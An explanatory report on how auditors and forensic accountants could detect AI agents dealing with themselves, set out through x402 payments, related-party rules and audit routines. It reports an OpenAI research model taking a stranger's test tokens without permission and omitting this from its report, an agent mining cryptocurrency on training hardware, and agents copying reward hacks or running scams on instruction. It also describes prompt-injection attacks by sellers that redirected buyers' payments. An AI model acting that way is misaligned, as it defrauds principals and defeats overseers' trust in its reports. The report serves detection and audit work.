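# Forensic accounting methods for detecting self-dealing by AI agents

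## What is self-dealing when the trader is an AI agent?

Forensic accounting is the examination of financial records for evidence of fraud, including self-dealing. Self-dealing occurs when someone with authority to act for another uses it to make a deal that benefits themselves, or someone close to them, at the other's expense. Directors, trustees and ordinary employees have all done it. AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, now hold such authority too. They buy, sell and make payments on behalf of people and companies, often in deals with other agents. How well the methods for detecting self-dealing by humans work on AI agents depends partly on what counts as self-dealing when the trader is software.

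### The purchasing manager

Suppose a purchasing manager at a retail chain secretly owns a packaging firm and orders boxes from it at $12 each when other suppliers would charge $10. The retailer overpays by $100,000 on 50,000 boxes. The invoices are genuine, the boxes arrive, and the manager had the authority to place the order. The purchase is self-dealing because the manager owns the supplier, but that ownership doesn't appear anywhere in the paperwork.

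In law the retailer is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent should act. The usual American statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under it, an agent owes the principal loyalty, may not use the position to take a material benefit from a third party, and may not deal with the principal "as or on behalf of an adverse party". That last rule applies whatever the price, so a manager who charged a fair $10 would still be in breach unless the retailer had consented after hearing the material facts. The legal encyclopedia entry *Self-Dealing* gives the example of a trustee who lends trust money to a business in which the trustee has a stake. The beneficiary can void the loan if the trustee never got permission. From here on, "self-dealing" means the narrower case that matters most to an investigator, in which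 the principal loses by the deal.

Accountants assess the same facts by looking at the counterparty. A *related party* has ties of ownership, control or influence to the trader, so the two may not bargain independently. The IASB, which writes international financial reporting rules, lists the ties that count in *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures*: control, significant influence, a senior management post and close family. The standard also puts the substance of a relationship above its legal form. Accountants worry that related parties may agree to terms that strangers would not accept, as when a company sells to its parent at cost. Dealing with a related party is not misconduct in itself, and the IASB calls such relationships a normal feature of business.

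The *arm's-length price* is the price that unconnected parties would agree on for the same deal. An investigator can look it up for boxes, but for unusual deals there may be no way to know it, as the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, concedes in *AS 2410*. The *beneficial owner* of a company is whoever ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. In the manager's case, the investigator's whole task is to find that person.

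### How an agent gets money to spend

An employee has an employer and a private bank account, but an AI agent usually has more parties behind it: the principal whose money it spends, the *operator*, and the developer that trained the underlying model. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the agent or its wallet, and may be the principal or an outside firm selling a service. Any of these parties could gain from a purchase.

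*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous financial agent as a system that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions by itself without human approval for each one, and interacts with outside systems. It grades autonomy from level 0, where the agent only gives advice, to level 3, where people set only high-level goals and constraints. At level 2, a person reviews the agent's transactions only periodically, so the agent can repeat a bad purchase many times before anyone looks.

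An agent's authority to spend usually takes the form of a wallet with limits. A wallet on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) is an address plus a private key, and anyone who can sign with the key can spend from the address. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* keep the key in the company's own infrastructure, never expose it to the language model, and cap what the agent can spend per session and per transaction. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) adds time limits, lists of approved counterparties and emergency revocation to the controls such wallets need.

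Another route is a signed mandate, as in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents. When no human will be present, the user signs a set of constraints that includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment provider check that purchase against the constraints.

Limits on how much an agent may spend, and on what, do not reveal who owns the seller. A list of approved suppliers could exclude a hidden affiliate, but only if someone other than the affiliate's owner drew up the list.

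### How an x402 payment works

x402 is an open standard for paying over the web. It takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange requests. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, released it in May 2025, and according to API Evangelist a foundation with about forty member organisations has run it since July 2026. Most payments are in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The project's own documentation, x402's *Facilitator*, sets out twelve steps, which reduce to five:

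1. **Request.** The agent asks a server for something, say a sales forecast.
2. **Payment demand.** The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the network, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. **Signed authorisation.** The agent's wallet signs a message and the agent repeats its request with the message attached. The message contains the paying address, the receiving address, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
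4. **Relay.** The server forwards the message to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the payer's balance, the time window and the match with the terms. If all is in order the server does the work, then asks the facilitator to submit the payment to the blockchain.
5. **Settlement.** The blockchain transfers the tokens. Once the facilitator has confirmation, the server delivers the forecast with a receipt that includes the transaction's identifier.

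The example payment in version 2 of the x402 specification is 10,000 units of USDC, or one cent, and its authorisation is valid for 65 seconds. The facilitator never holds the money. It also cannot redirect the payment, because the signature covers the recipient and the amount. Coinbase's *x402* repository makes this ban on redirecting payments a principle for every payment method added to the standard. A server can also submit the payment itself, without a facilitator.

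The ledger shows an investigator the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not the request, the quoted terms or the forecast. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the web exchange leaves no mark on the chain, so an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer made by signed authorisation. The ledger also does not name an owner. Cloudflare, which supports x402 on its network, notes that a client needs only a wallet, with no account or credentials.

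The facilitator appears as the sender of the transaction because it broadcasts the payment and covers the network fee, but the payer is whoever signed. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) distinguishes both from the operator, who may control many paying and receiving wallets. The entries can therefore make unrelated parties look connected because they share a facilitator, or hide that one operator controls two wallets.

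### Four ways to deal with oneself

In a hypothetical case, a retailer hires a software firm, the operator, to run its buying. The operator's purchasing agent, P, spends the retailer's money from a wallet with a daily cap. P buys sales forecasts, one request at a time, from three suppliers, A, B and C. A and B are independent and charge 10 cents per forecast. C, which the operator secretly runs, charges 13 cents for a forecast that is no better. If P sends C 10,000 requests a day, the retailer overpays by $300 a day, in payments so small that nobody would think to check any one of them.

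When P buys from C, the operator is using its agent to trade with its own affiliate. This is the same fraud as the purchasing manager's, but carried out through software. The operator has the interest in the sale and devised the plan, while P may contain only a rule that ranks C first. Existing law handles this case fairly well, because the operator is a firm that agreed to act for the retailer and then sold to the retailer through a company it controls.

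An agent might instead favour its developer, or copies of itself. Suppose B sells through an agent that runs on the same model as P, and P accepts worse terms from B's agent than it would from A's. P's operator gains nothing and may not know about it. B's owners gain, though their only link to P is a shared software supplier. Licensing the same model does not make two companies related parties under the IASB's list, and the standard expressly excludes a supplier on which a company merely depends. To catch this case, an investigator has to treat the shared model as a form of influence, which extends the accounting definition.

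An agent may also divert value for an end its principal never set. P might rent computing capacity to keep itself running, or move funds to a wallet that neither the retailer nor the operator opened. No human has to profit from it. If P rents the capacity from an honest company at the market rate, the purchase shows neither of the signs that exposed the purchasing manager, a related seller and an unfair price. The purchase is wrong because the retailer had no use for it.

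Finally, an agent can accidentally trade with another agent that has the same owner. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that resells forecasts it no longer needs, and P buys from it through a marketplace that displays only wallet addresses. The money, less fees, moves from one of the retailer's wallets to another. Nobody has profited at the retailer's expense, so strictly this is not self-dealing. But it leaves the same trail as *wash trading*, in which one party controls both sides of a trade and ownership does not really change, so any test that looks for common control will flag it.

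### Collusion, error and hijacking

*Collusion*, which is secret coordination between parties who ought to act independently, can leave traces similar to those of self-dealing. If A and B agree to raise their price to 13 cents, the retailer loses the same 3 cents a forecast, but A and B still have separate interests and neither has misused authority that the retailer gave it. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists collusion separately from the creation of false identities by one actor, and the latter is much closer to what P's operator is doing with C. Collusion and self-dealing can overlap. If A paid P's operator a kickback for orders, that would be both collusion with A and a breach of the operator's duty to the retailer.

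AI agents make plain errors often enough that an investigator has to expect them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and an experimental shop run by Anthropic's Claude model in which customers talked the system into selling at a loss. Neither case involved an affiliate. One would expect mistakes to be spread across counterparties, whereas P's overpayments all go to the same one. This pattern isn't proof of self-dealing, because a software fault can also send every order to one seller.

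In a hijacking, an outsider takes over the agent's decisions, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The outsider collects the money but had no authority from the principal to abuse. Mao and colleagues treat hijacking as a separate security threat. On the ledger, though, a hijacked P that pays an attacker's wallet may look the same as a P that pays C, and an operator whose affiliate was discovered would have a strong incentive to blame a hacker. An investigator can distinguish the two cases only by learning who controls the receiving wallet.

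### Interest and intent

Much of the legal vocabulary presupposes a person. In the American Law Institute's text, agency arises when one "person" assents to act for another. An agent's authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants. The principal's consent excuses a conflict only if the agent sought it in good faith and disclosed what it knew. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook writer on agency law, concludes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The accounting definitions are only slightly broader. A related party must be a "person or entity", and key managers are "persons" with authority over a company's activities, so these definitions leave out P even if it makes every purchase.

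Some legal commentators want to apply the rules for human agents to software anyway. Desai and Riedl think this is a mistake. They would treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. They also find that computer science's account of agents omits loyalty and conflict of interest, and argue that developers should address both in training. Gong would keep responsibility with the human or institutional principal and require records of what the software did. None of these positions depends on P having an interest of its own or settles whether it could have one.

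Detection can also leave motive open. The IASB defines a related party transaction as a transfer of resources, services or obligations between related parties, "regardless of whether a price is charged", and doesn't mention motive. To show that the retailer is losing money to its own operator, an investigator needs to establish who controls C, what A and B charge for the same forecast, and where C's takings go next. These facts would be the same whether the operator planned the scheme or P drifted into it through some quirk of training. Motive matters when someone has to decide whether to prosecute the operator or retrain the model.

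The approach works best for the hidden affiliate, where the money ends up with an identifiable owner. It is weaker for favouritism between copies of a model, because B's owners have no connection to P and the payments look like ordinary trade. It is weakest where P pays fair prices for things that serve its own goals. The payment trail then looks normal, and an investigator would have to know what the retailer asked P to do.

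## Have AI agents been seen to deal with themselves or favour their own side?

The evidence on the four cases is very uneven. Accidental self-trading is the best measured, because researchers can count it in a simulated market. Many experiments have studied favouritism, but few involve purchases. A handful of incident reports describe agents that used money or computing power without permission. There is no direct evidence on the hidden affiliate, the case closest to ordinary fraud, only experiments in which agents followed instructions to run scams.

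### Accidental self-trading

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a simulated exchange for 1,680 sessions. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and once a minute the model received the open buy and sell orders, including its own, and replied with new orders or cancellations. In half the sessions, its task was to buy a set quantity cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, a trader who keeps offers to buy and sell open at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

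The buying sessions produced no alerts, but the market makers sometimes traded with themselves when a new order matched one of their own offers that was still open. With no controls and only the task in its instructions, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut that to 2 of 30. Haiku did it in only 3 of 240 sessions, so there was little self-trading for the reminder to prevent. The reminder also made Haiku trade about a fifth less.

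These self-trades look like carelessness. An account gains nothing by selling to itself, and the model most likely moved one of its prices without cancelling an old offer on the other side. An exchange that ran a wash-trading test on Sonnet's account would still have flagged a third of those first sessions, though probably none of them involved fraud.

An exchange can prevent self-trades by rejecting any order that would match another from the same account. With that check in place, the number of sessions with a self-trade fell to zero. The full set of controls reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly through rules other than this check. Of the 89 orders the controls rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels one account could occupy, and only 16 would have been self-trades.

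The zero is weak evidence about Sonnet's behaviour. The alarm goes off when one account is both buyer and seller in a completed trade. The control stops every such trade before it completes, so the alarm would not have gone off even for a trader attempting wash trades all day. Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for another of their alarms. If a control caps an account's open orders at twice the normal depth of the market, an alarm set at three times that depth can never go off. An auditor who wants to know how an agent behaves therefore has to count the orders the control rejected. Sonnet's 16 rejected orders show that it still had the habit.

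The check also works only because the exchange knows that both orders come from one account. In the forecasting example, the retailer's two agents hold separate wallets, so a marketplace that sees only wallet addresses could not apply the check.

Nandi and colleagues also tested how well software can detect deliberate manipulation. They used a program to search for order patterns that would evade their written rules, and trained a statistical detector to recognise patterns of that family. In 2,400 test sessions, the detector caught all of the manipulation and the written rules caught none. The detector also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large honest market maker, but none of 400 sessions by other honest traders. Because the training examples and test patterns came from the same family, the detector might miss a manipulator who used a different method.

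### Favouritism towards text written by models

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the machine descriptions. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. For comparison, 13 research assistants chose between descriptions without knowing who had written which.

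Share of choices that went to the model-written description:

| Items | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap was widest for products, the closest of the three categories to a purchasing agent's work. The human choices are a check on quality, because people should also have preferred the model-written advertisements if those were simply better. The check is rough because there were only six people per category. None of the models is newer than 2024.

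Even taken at face value, the result shows bias but not self-dealing. Any seller can benefit by having a model write its advertisement. A model would be favouring its own side only if it preferred its own text to text by other models.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and did not find that models prefer their own prose to that of other models. For products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, so any such preference is probably smaller than that. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares the interest. The counts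 are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Some evidence suggests that AI models favour related models. In a 2026 experiment by Awuni and colleagues, described in Żatuchin's review, models grading answers raised the scores of models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues (2026) found increases of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 points within the Gemma family on clinical questions. Models are less consistent in favouring their own answers. When Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down.

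A modest same-family preference in grading therefore seems likely, at least for some models. But grading an answer is very different from spending money, and none of these experiments had an agent buy its developer's product or buy from a seller that ran on the same model. It is still unknown whether P would accept worse terms from B's agent because the two are copies.

### Favouritism towards whoever answers first

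*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real purchasing, using a simulated market built at Microsoft in which agents represented both customers and businesses. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers searched among 300 restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received proposals and paid. Each buying agent was instructed to meet all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

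The agents barely compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and seldom accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. Most models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses their searches returned.

Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives. The study's design supports this, since no buying agent had a stake in any seller. But an operator that ran both buying agent P and supplier C could exploit the bias toward the fastest reply by making C the fastest, and so win most of P's orders. P's instructions would not need a rule ranking C first, so an investigator who read them would find nothing wrong.

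An honest supplier with fast servers would produce the same pattern, so a heavy concentration of orders with one seller is poor evidence of self-dealing until someone has checked the reply times. The price evidence may also be incomplete. If P never asked A or B for a quote, its records contain no competing price to compare with C's 13 cents.

Some sellers in the simulation instead hid commands in their business descriptions to try to take over the buyers' decisions. These attacks often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models, while Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well compare offers more carefully.

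### Money and computing power used without permission

The reported incident that best fits diversion involved ROME, an experimental agent. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that researchers found ROME mining cryptocurrency (running heavy calculations in return for coins) on graphics processors meant for its own training. They had not told it to do this, and they wrote that the behaviour also went beyond the limits of its test environment. Tyson, a news editor at Tom's Hardware, concludes that such agents need tighter limits on their tools and checks on their authority.

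ROME used its principal's resources in a way the principal had not chosen, much as P would by renting computing capacity to keep itself running. This doesn't show that ROME had a purpose of its own, since the mining could have been a by-product of trial and error in training. The harder problem for an investigator is that the loss is computing time, so there is no seller or invoice to examine. The evidence would be in the usage logs and the wallet that received the coins.

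Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes a case that did involve a payment. In June 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI had to update a trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Running code there costs small fees in test tokens, and the model had neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend. After trying and failing to get free tokens, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public, and found one that held enough to cover the fees. According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

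The model took a stranger's tokens to finish its principal's task, so the principal, if anyone, gained, and this was not self-dealing in the sense used here. An auditor should worry more that the model left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered it three months later, in an audit of earlier runs. The agent's report would have been useless as evidence, but its logs contained both the act and the reasoning behind it.

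### Hidden affiliates and group misconduct

Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent steering a principal's purchases to a company its operator secretly owned. This may be because agents have not had spending power for long enough, or because such schemes have gone unnoticed.

Agents could carry out a scheme of this kind. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them language-model agents. The fraudsters were told to get as much money as they could out of the others. They could recognise one another's posts, confer in private and choose their own tactics. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 took money from 41% of the users, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2% for several weaker models. The models hardly ever refused, except for Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing.

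One mid-sized model, Qwen 2.5 32B, played all the victims, so the percentages don't carry over to human targets. The fraudsters were also following orders, so the experiment shows that agents can commit fraud but not whether they tend to. For the hidden affiliate, though, the ability is most of what matters, because the operator supplies the motive.

Newer models may refuse more often. When Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to devise trading patterns that would evade surveillance, it declined in all 240 rounds. But that request stated its purpose openly. An operator who wanted P to favour C would only have to tell it to rank C first, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

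Misconduct can also spread among agents whose instructions forbid it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to rig their code to pass, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

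Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code and its label cheated anyway. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. After warnings from honest teammates, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet ruled on the first cheat, and 82% if it had accepted it. Vaid thinks that agents treat acceptance as permission, but acknowledges that a visible cheat also shows them a method that works.

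Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

These agents had no affiliates and handled no money, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are still relevant to how an overpayment might spread. Suppose the retailer ran 50 purchasing agents that shared a log of past orders, and one paid C's higher price without objection. If purchasing agents behave as the coding agents did, others could treat that order as a precedent, and C would win business from agents its owner had never influenced. Vaid's experiments did not test this, since every task was a programming problem.

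### How common is it?

Nobody knows how often AI agents deal with themselves or favour their own side in ordinary use. A rate such as Sonnet's 10 sessions in 30 applies only to one task with the controls switched off. Incident reports cannot give a rate either, because they do not include the total number of sessions. Grigera Naón puts OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour at 19 incidents, but they range from unauthorised data access to changes in business systems, and the company can list only what it has found. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who describe agents acting independently of their users' instructions, though some of these cases may be errors or hijackings.

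Better records would help investigators, but even researchers rarely keep them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of trading agents built on language models and found none that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Without such records, an investigator has to work from the payments and what is known about who made and received them.

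## How do auditors find hidden related parties, and would it work for agents?

AS 2410, the PCAOB's standard on related parties, gives auditors of public companies in the United States a routine for finding out who is behind a payment. The auditor has to decide whether a company has identified its related parties and disclosed its dealings with them, which is a narrower task than detecting theft. Managers may be hiding an affiliate or may not know about it, so the routine includes a search for undisclosed ties.

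### The audit routine

In the case of the purchasing manager who secretly owns the packaging firm, the auditor starts with the retailer's procedures for identifying related parties and for approving and recording deals with them. If the retailer asks only its directors to declare outside interests, it hasn't asked the purchasing manager, and the auditor can spot that gap before examining any invoices.

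Next the auditor asks management who the related parties are and whether they have changed since last year. The auditor also asks where each one is located, how big it is, who owns it, and why the company dealt with it and not a stranger. Management must also identify any deals that bypassed the usual approval. The auditor then puts the same questions to others who may know, such as the staff who process orders, internal auditors, in-house lawyers and the human resources department. The purchasing manager will probably lie, but a clerk who has wondered why every box comes from the same firm might tell the truth. The auditor also asks the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, whether it has any concerns.

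AS 2410 requires the auditor to test whether the resulting list of related parties is accurate and complete, including by reading the minutes of shareholders' and directors' meetings. If anything suggests that a party is missing, the auditor must determine whether the relationship exists, using procedures that "extend beyond inquiry of management". For the packaging firm, that could mean looking up its owner in a company register. If the auditor finds an undisclosed relationship, they must find out why nobody disclosed it, look for other deals with the same party and consider whether the omission suggests fraud.

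The auditor also examines the deals themselves. For any related-party deal that is risky or that the accounts must disclose, the auditor reads the contract, compares its terms with the explanations people gave, and checks who approved it, to learn whether the deal had a business purpose. The boxes would have a clear purpose because a retailer needs them, but a consulting contract that produced no advice would not. Management may state in the accounts that a deal was at arm's length. If the auditor can't find enough evidence for that statement and management refuses to change it, the auditor should issue a qualified or adverse opinion, which is a public warning about part or all of the accounts.

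### Warning signs and where they turn up

An appendix to AS 2410 lists 14 signs of an undisclosed related party. The most telling are deals on terms that a stranger would rarely offer or accept, such as an interest-free loan with no repayment date, or a company giving its customer the money to pay for a purchase. Another is a sale below the market price to a middleman who has no apparent function and resells at a higher price. Most of the 14 concern sales and loans, and few fit a buyer who overpays. The exceptions are prices far from the market price and deals in which similar sums go out and come back.

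The appendix also names 16 places to look. Some are obvious, such as shareholder registers and conflict-of-interest statements. Others come from ordinary business: life insurance policies the company bought, the names of its pension trustees, executives' expense claims, and invoices from outside lawyers. These are useful because nobody wrote them for the auditor. If a lawyer billed for setting up a company that isn't on management's list, for example, management would struggle to explain the omission.

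### Matching records and mapping ties

Auditors can also search for ties by computer, using record matching to compare suppliers' details with those of employees, directors and other suppliers and find any shared address, director, phone number or bank account. *Identifying Undisclosed Related Party Relationships and Revenue Recognition Irregularities* (Liang, 2026) proposes rules of this kind for the planning stage of an audit, when the auditor decides where to look.

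A matching program first puts the details into a standard form, so that "Flat 2, 12 High St." and "12 High Street, Flat 2" count as the same address. It then compares every supplier with every employee, which produces false matches because there are so many pairs. A retailer with 2,000 suppliers and 5,000 employees has 10 million pairs to check. If one in every 100,000 unconnected pairs shares an address, about 100 of the matches will be coincidences.

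The auditor therefore has to weigh each match by how rare it is. Thousands of unconnected companies may use the same company-formation agent's address, but they almost never share a bank account. Two matching details are much better evidence than one if they are independent. A shared address and landline, for example, may only mean that two firms rent desks in the same building.

If the manager put the packaging firm in a brother's name, a direct comparison would find nothing. The auditor would need a graph, which maps people, companies, addresses and accounts as points and the ties between them as lines. The program could then follow the ties from the manager to the brother, then to a holding company, and then to the packaging firm. Searching longer paths finds more hidden owners but also flags more innocent people. If each point has ten ties, three steps can reach about 1,000 others.

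Mao, Li and Zhu tested whether such graphs help predict fraud (*International Review of Economics & Finance*, 2026). They mapped 3,793 listed companies together with 68,571 related companies and 6,072 related individuals. They used a graph neural network, which describes each company partly by the features of whatever it is linked to, and combined the result with conventional financial indicators. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent company a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one.

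Adding related-party data raised AUC by 1.67%, and adding the structure of the network raised it by a further 3.04%. If the financial indicators alone ranked 80 of every 100 pairs correctly, the full model would rank about 84 or 85 correctly. That gain helps in choosing which companies to audit first, but the model is still far from identifying the guilty ones. A graph built from ties that companies reported also can't include the tie the purchasing manager concealed.

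### Disclosed ties are weak evidence

A simpler comparison suggests that a disclosed related-party deal is only weak evidence of fraud. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Hermanson and colleagues, 2010), commissioned by COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, studied 347 American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, had accused them of accounting fraud in cases published from 1998 to 2007. For 203 of the companies, the researchers could compare shareholder filings with those of a similar company that had not been accused. Of the accused companies, 79% had disclosed a related-party deal, compared with 71% of the others.

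The likelihood ratio measures how far such a sign should shift an investigator's opinion. It is the share of guilty companies that show the sign divided by the share of innocent ones that do:

0.79 / 0.71 = 1.11

Suppose 2% of companies are committing fraud. Learning that a company has disclosed a related-party deal multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.11, which raises the probability from 2% to about 2.2%. Among 10,000 companies, 158 of the 200 committing fraud would have disclosed a related-party deal, but so would 6,958 of the 9,800 honest ones. An auditor who investigated every company that disclosed such a deal would look at 44 honest companies for every fraudulent one.

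Even this small effect is uncertain. If the two groups were really alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time, and it was not statistically significant in either of the two shorter periods that Beasley and colleagues tested separately. A change of auditor was a better sign. It occurred at 26% of the accused companies and 12% of the others, which would raise a 2% suspicion to about 4%. Contrary to expectation, outside directors related to a company officer were less common at the accused companies (6%) than at the others (13%). Most of these cases involved falsified accounts, and only 14% involved misappropriation of assets, so the ratio for self-dealing alone could be different.

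The type of related-party deal seems to matter more than whether one exists. Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2017), in *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?*, collected the deals disclosed by S&P 1500 companies for 2001, 2004 and 2007. Companies with such deals were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. The link was concentrated in deals that seemed to reflect the standards of the company's leaders, and was weaker for deals with a more obvious business need. P's purchases from C would look like they met a business need, since the retailer does want sales forecasts.

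None of these figures measures hidden ties, which matter most in self-dealing. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for hidden ties, because nobody knows how many honest companies also have ties they failed to report. A hidden tie should still be much stronger evidence than a disclosed one, since most companies in both groups disclosed related-party deals, while an honest manager has little reason to keep a supplier's ownership secret.

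### Why auditors miss them

*Deficiencies in Auditing Related-Party Transactions* examined 43 cases in which the SEC took action against auditors over related-party deals. It attributed the failures more to a lack of scepticism and care than to weak auditing standards, and concluded that new rules would probably not have prevented them. A speaker introducing the PCAOB's *Proposed Auditing Standard on Related Parties* in 2012 took a similar view and also cited poor training.

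The choice of cases favours that conclusion, because the SEC generally penalises auditors for falling short of existing standards. An auditor who fully followed a weak standard and still missed a fraud would be unlikely to appear among the 43.

The standard at the time, the PCAOB's *AU Section 334*, was also rather loose. It listed procedures for auditors to consider, not all of which might be needed in every audit. In 2014 the PCAOB replaced this guidance with requirements, then called AS 18 and now AS 2410. *Economic Consequences of AS 18* (Hope, Lu and Peng, 2025) found that companies afterwards made fewer related-party deals and were less likely to have to correct their accounts. The effect was strongest at smaller companies and where the deals mainly benefited insiders such as the chief executive or a leading shareholder.

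*Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards*, a working paper on the same change, compared the affected companies with a matched control group. The fall was concentrated in loans, donations to related charities, consulting and other deals outside the core business. The paper acknowledges that some companies may have dropped honest deals to avoid the extra paperwork. Still, the rules seem to have made a difference, which suggests that the 43 cases understate the value of mandatory checks.

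### The same routine with P and C

In the forecasting example, the auditor can most easily question the retailer's managers, but they are the victims. They believe that A, B and C are independent suppliers, so their answers will be honest but wrong. The operator knows that the suppliers aren't all independent, but the auditor may have no right to see an outside firm's records unless the retailer's contract provides for it. Questioning P is unlikely to help. If P has only a rule that ranks C first, it has no information about who owns C. An agent may also omit important facts from its account of its own conduct, as OpenAI's research model did when it failed to report that it had spent a stranger's tokens.

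Other steps carry over better to agents. The auditor can find out who chose the three suppliers, who wrote P's ranking rule and who can change it. A dated history of P's instructions and settings would be the closest equivalent to board minutes. The volume of payments need not be a problem, because AS 2410 lets auditors test a selection of deals when a company has properly grouped similar ones for disclosure.

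The size of the fraud is a bigger problem. C takes in about $475,000 a year from the retailer, of which some $110,000 is overpayment. Deloitte's *5.3 Related-Party Transactions* explains that American accounting rules require disclosure of *material* related-party deals, meaning those large or important enough to matter to readers of the accounts. C's deal might not be material for a big retailer, so an auditor could leave it out of the accounts even after learning who owns C. The retailer would therefore need a forensic accountant whose job is to find the loss.

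To match records for agents, an investigator could compare who pays for each agent's servers, who registered its web domain, which wallet first sent it money and which bank account receives its revenue, instead of home addresses and phone numbers. Matches will be harder to find if the operator is careful, because a second wallet is free and takes seconds to create, while a second bank account usually requires proof of identity. Finding no match between P and C would therefore be weak evidence that they are unconnected. False matches will also be common, since many honest agents use the same cloud provider or payment facilitator.

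### Which ties should count?

Before looking for related agents, the auditor has to decide what makes two agents related. Six ties are plausible candidates, but some miss C and others catch a large part of the market:

| Tie | Does it link P and C? | Honest pairs it would also catch |
|---|---|---|
| Common operator | Yes, the operator runs both | Clients of one agent service who trade with each other |
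| Wallet funder | Probably not | Customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange |
| Developer | Only if one company trained the models behind both | A large part of the market |
| Base model | Only if both run on the same one | Nearly as many |
| Shared memory | Yes, if the operator keeps both agents' notes in one private store | Few |
| Delegated authority | Yes, if the operator gives both their orders | Two agents working for the same company |

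Grouping wallets by their source of funds is of limited use for linking P and C. P spends the retailer's money, so the retailer funded its wallet, whereas the operator would have funded C's. The method works better when an operator trades with itself using its own money. For P and C, the auditor would do better to check whether C's takings end up in the account where the operator receives its fees.

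Sharing a base model is too broad a test for whether two agents are related parties. Suppose three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. Two agents picked at random would share a model 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Even if every dishonest pair shared a model, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, so a 2% suspicion that a pair is dishonest would rise only to about 5%. If one model dominated the market, nearly all agents would count as related, and the label would be almost useless. The experiments so far also show favouritism between related models only in grading, not in buying.

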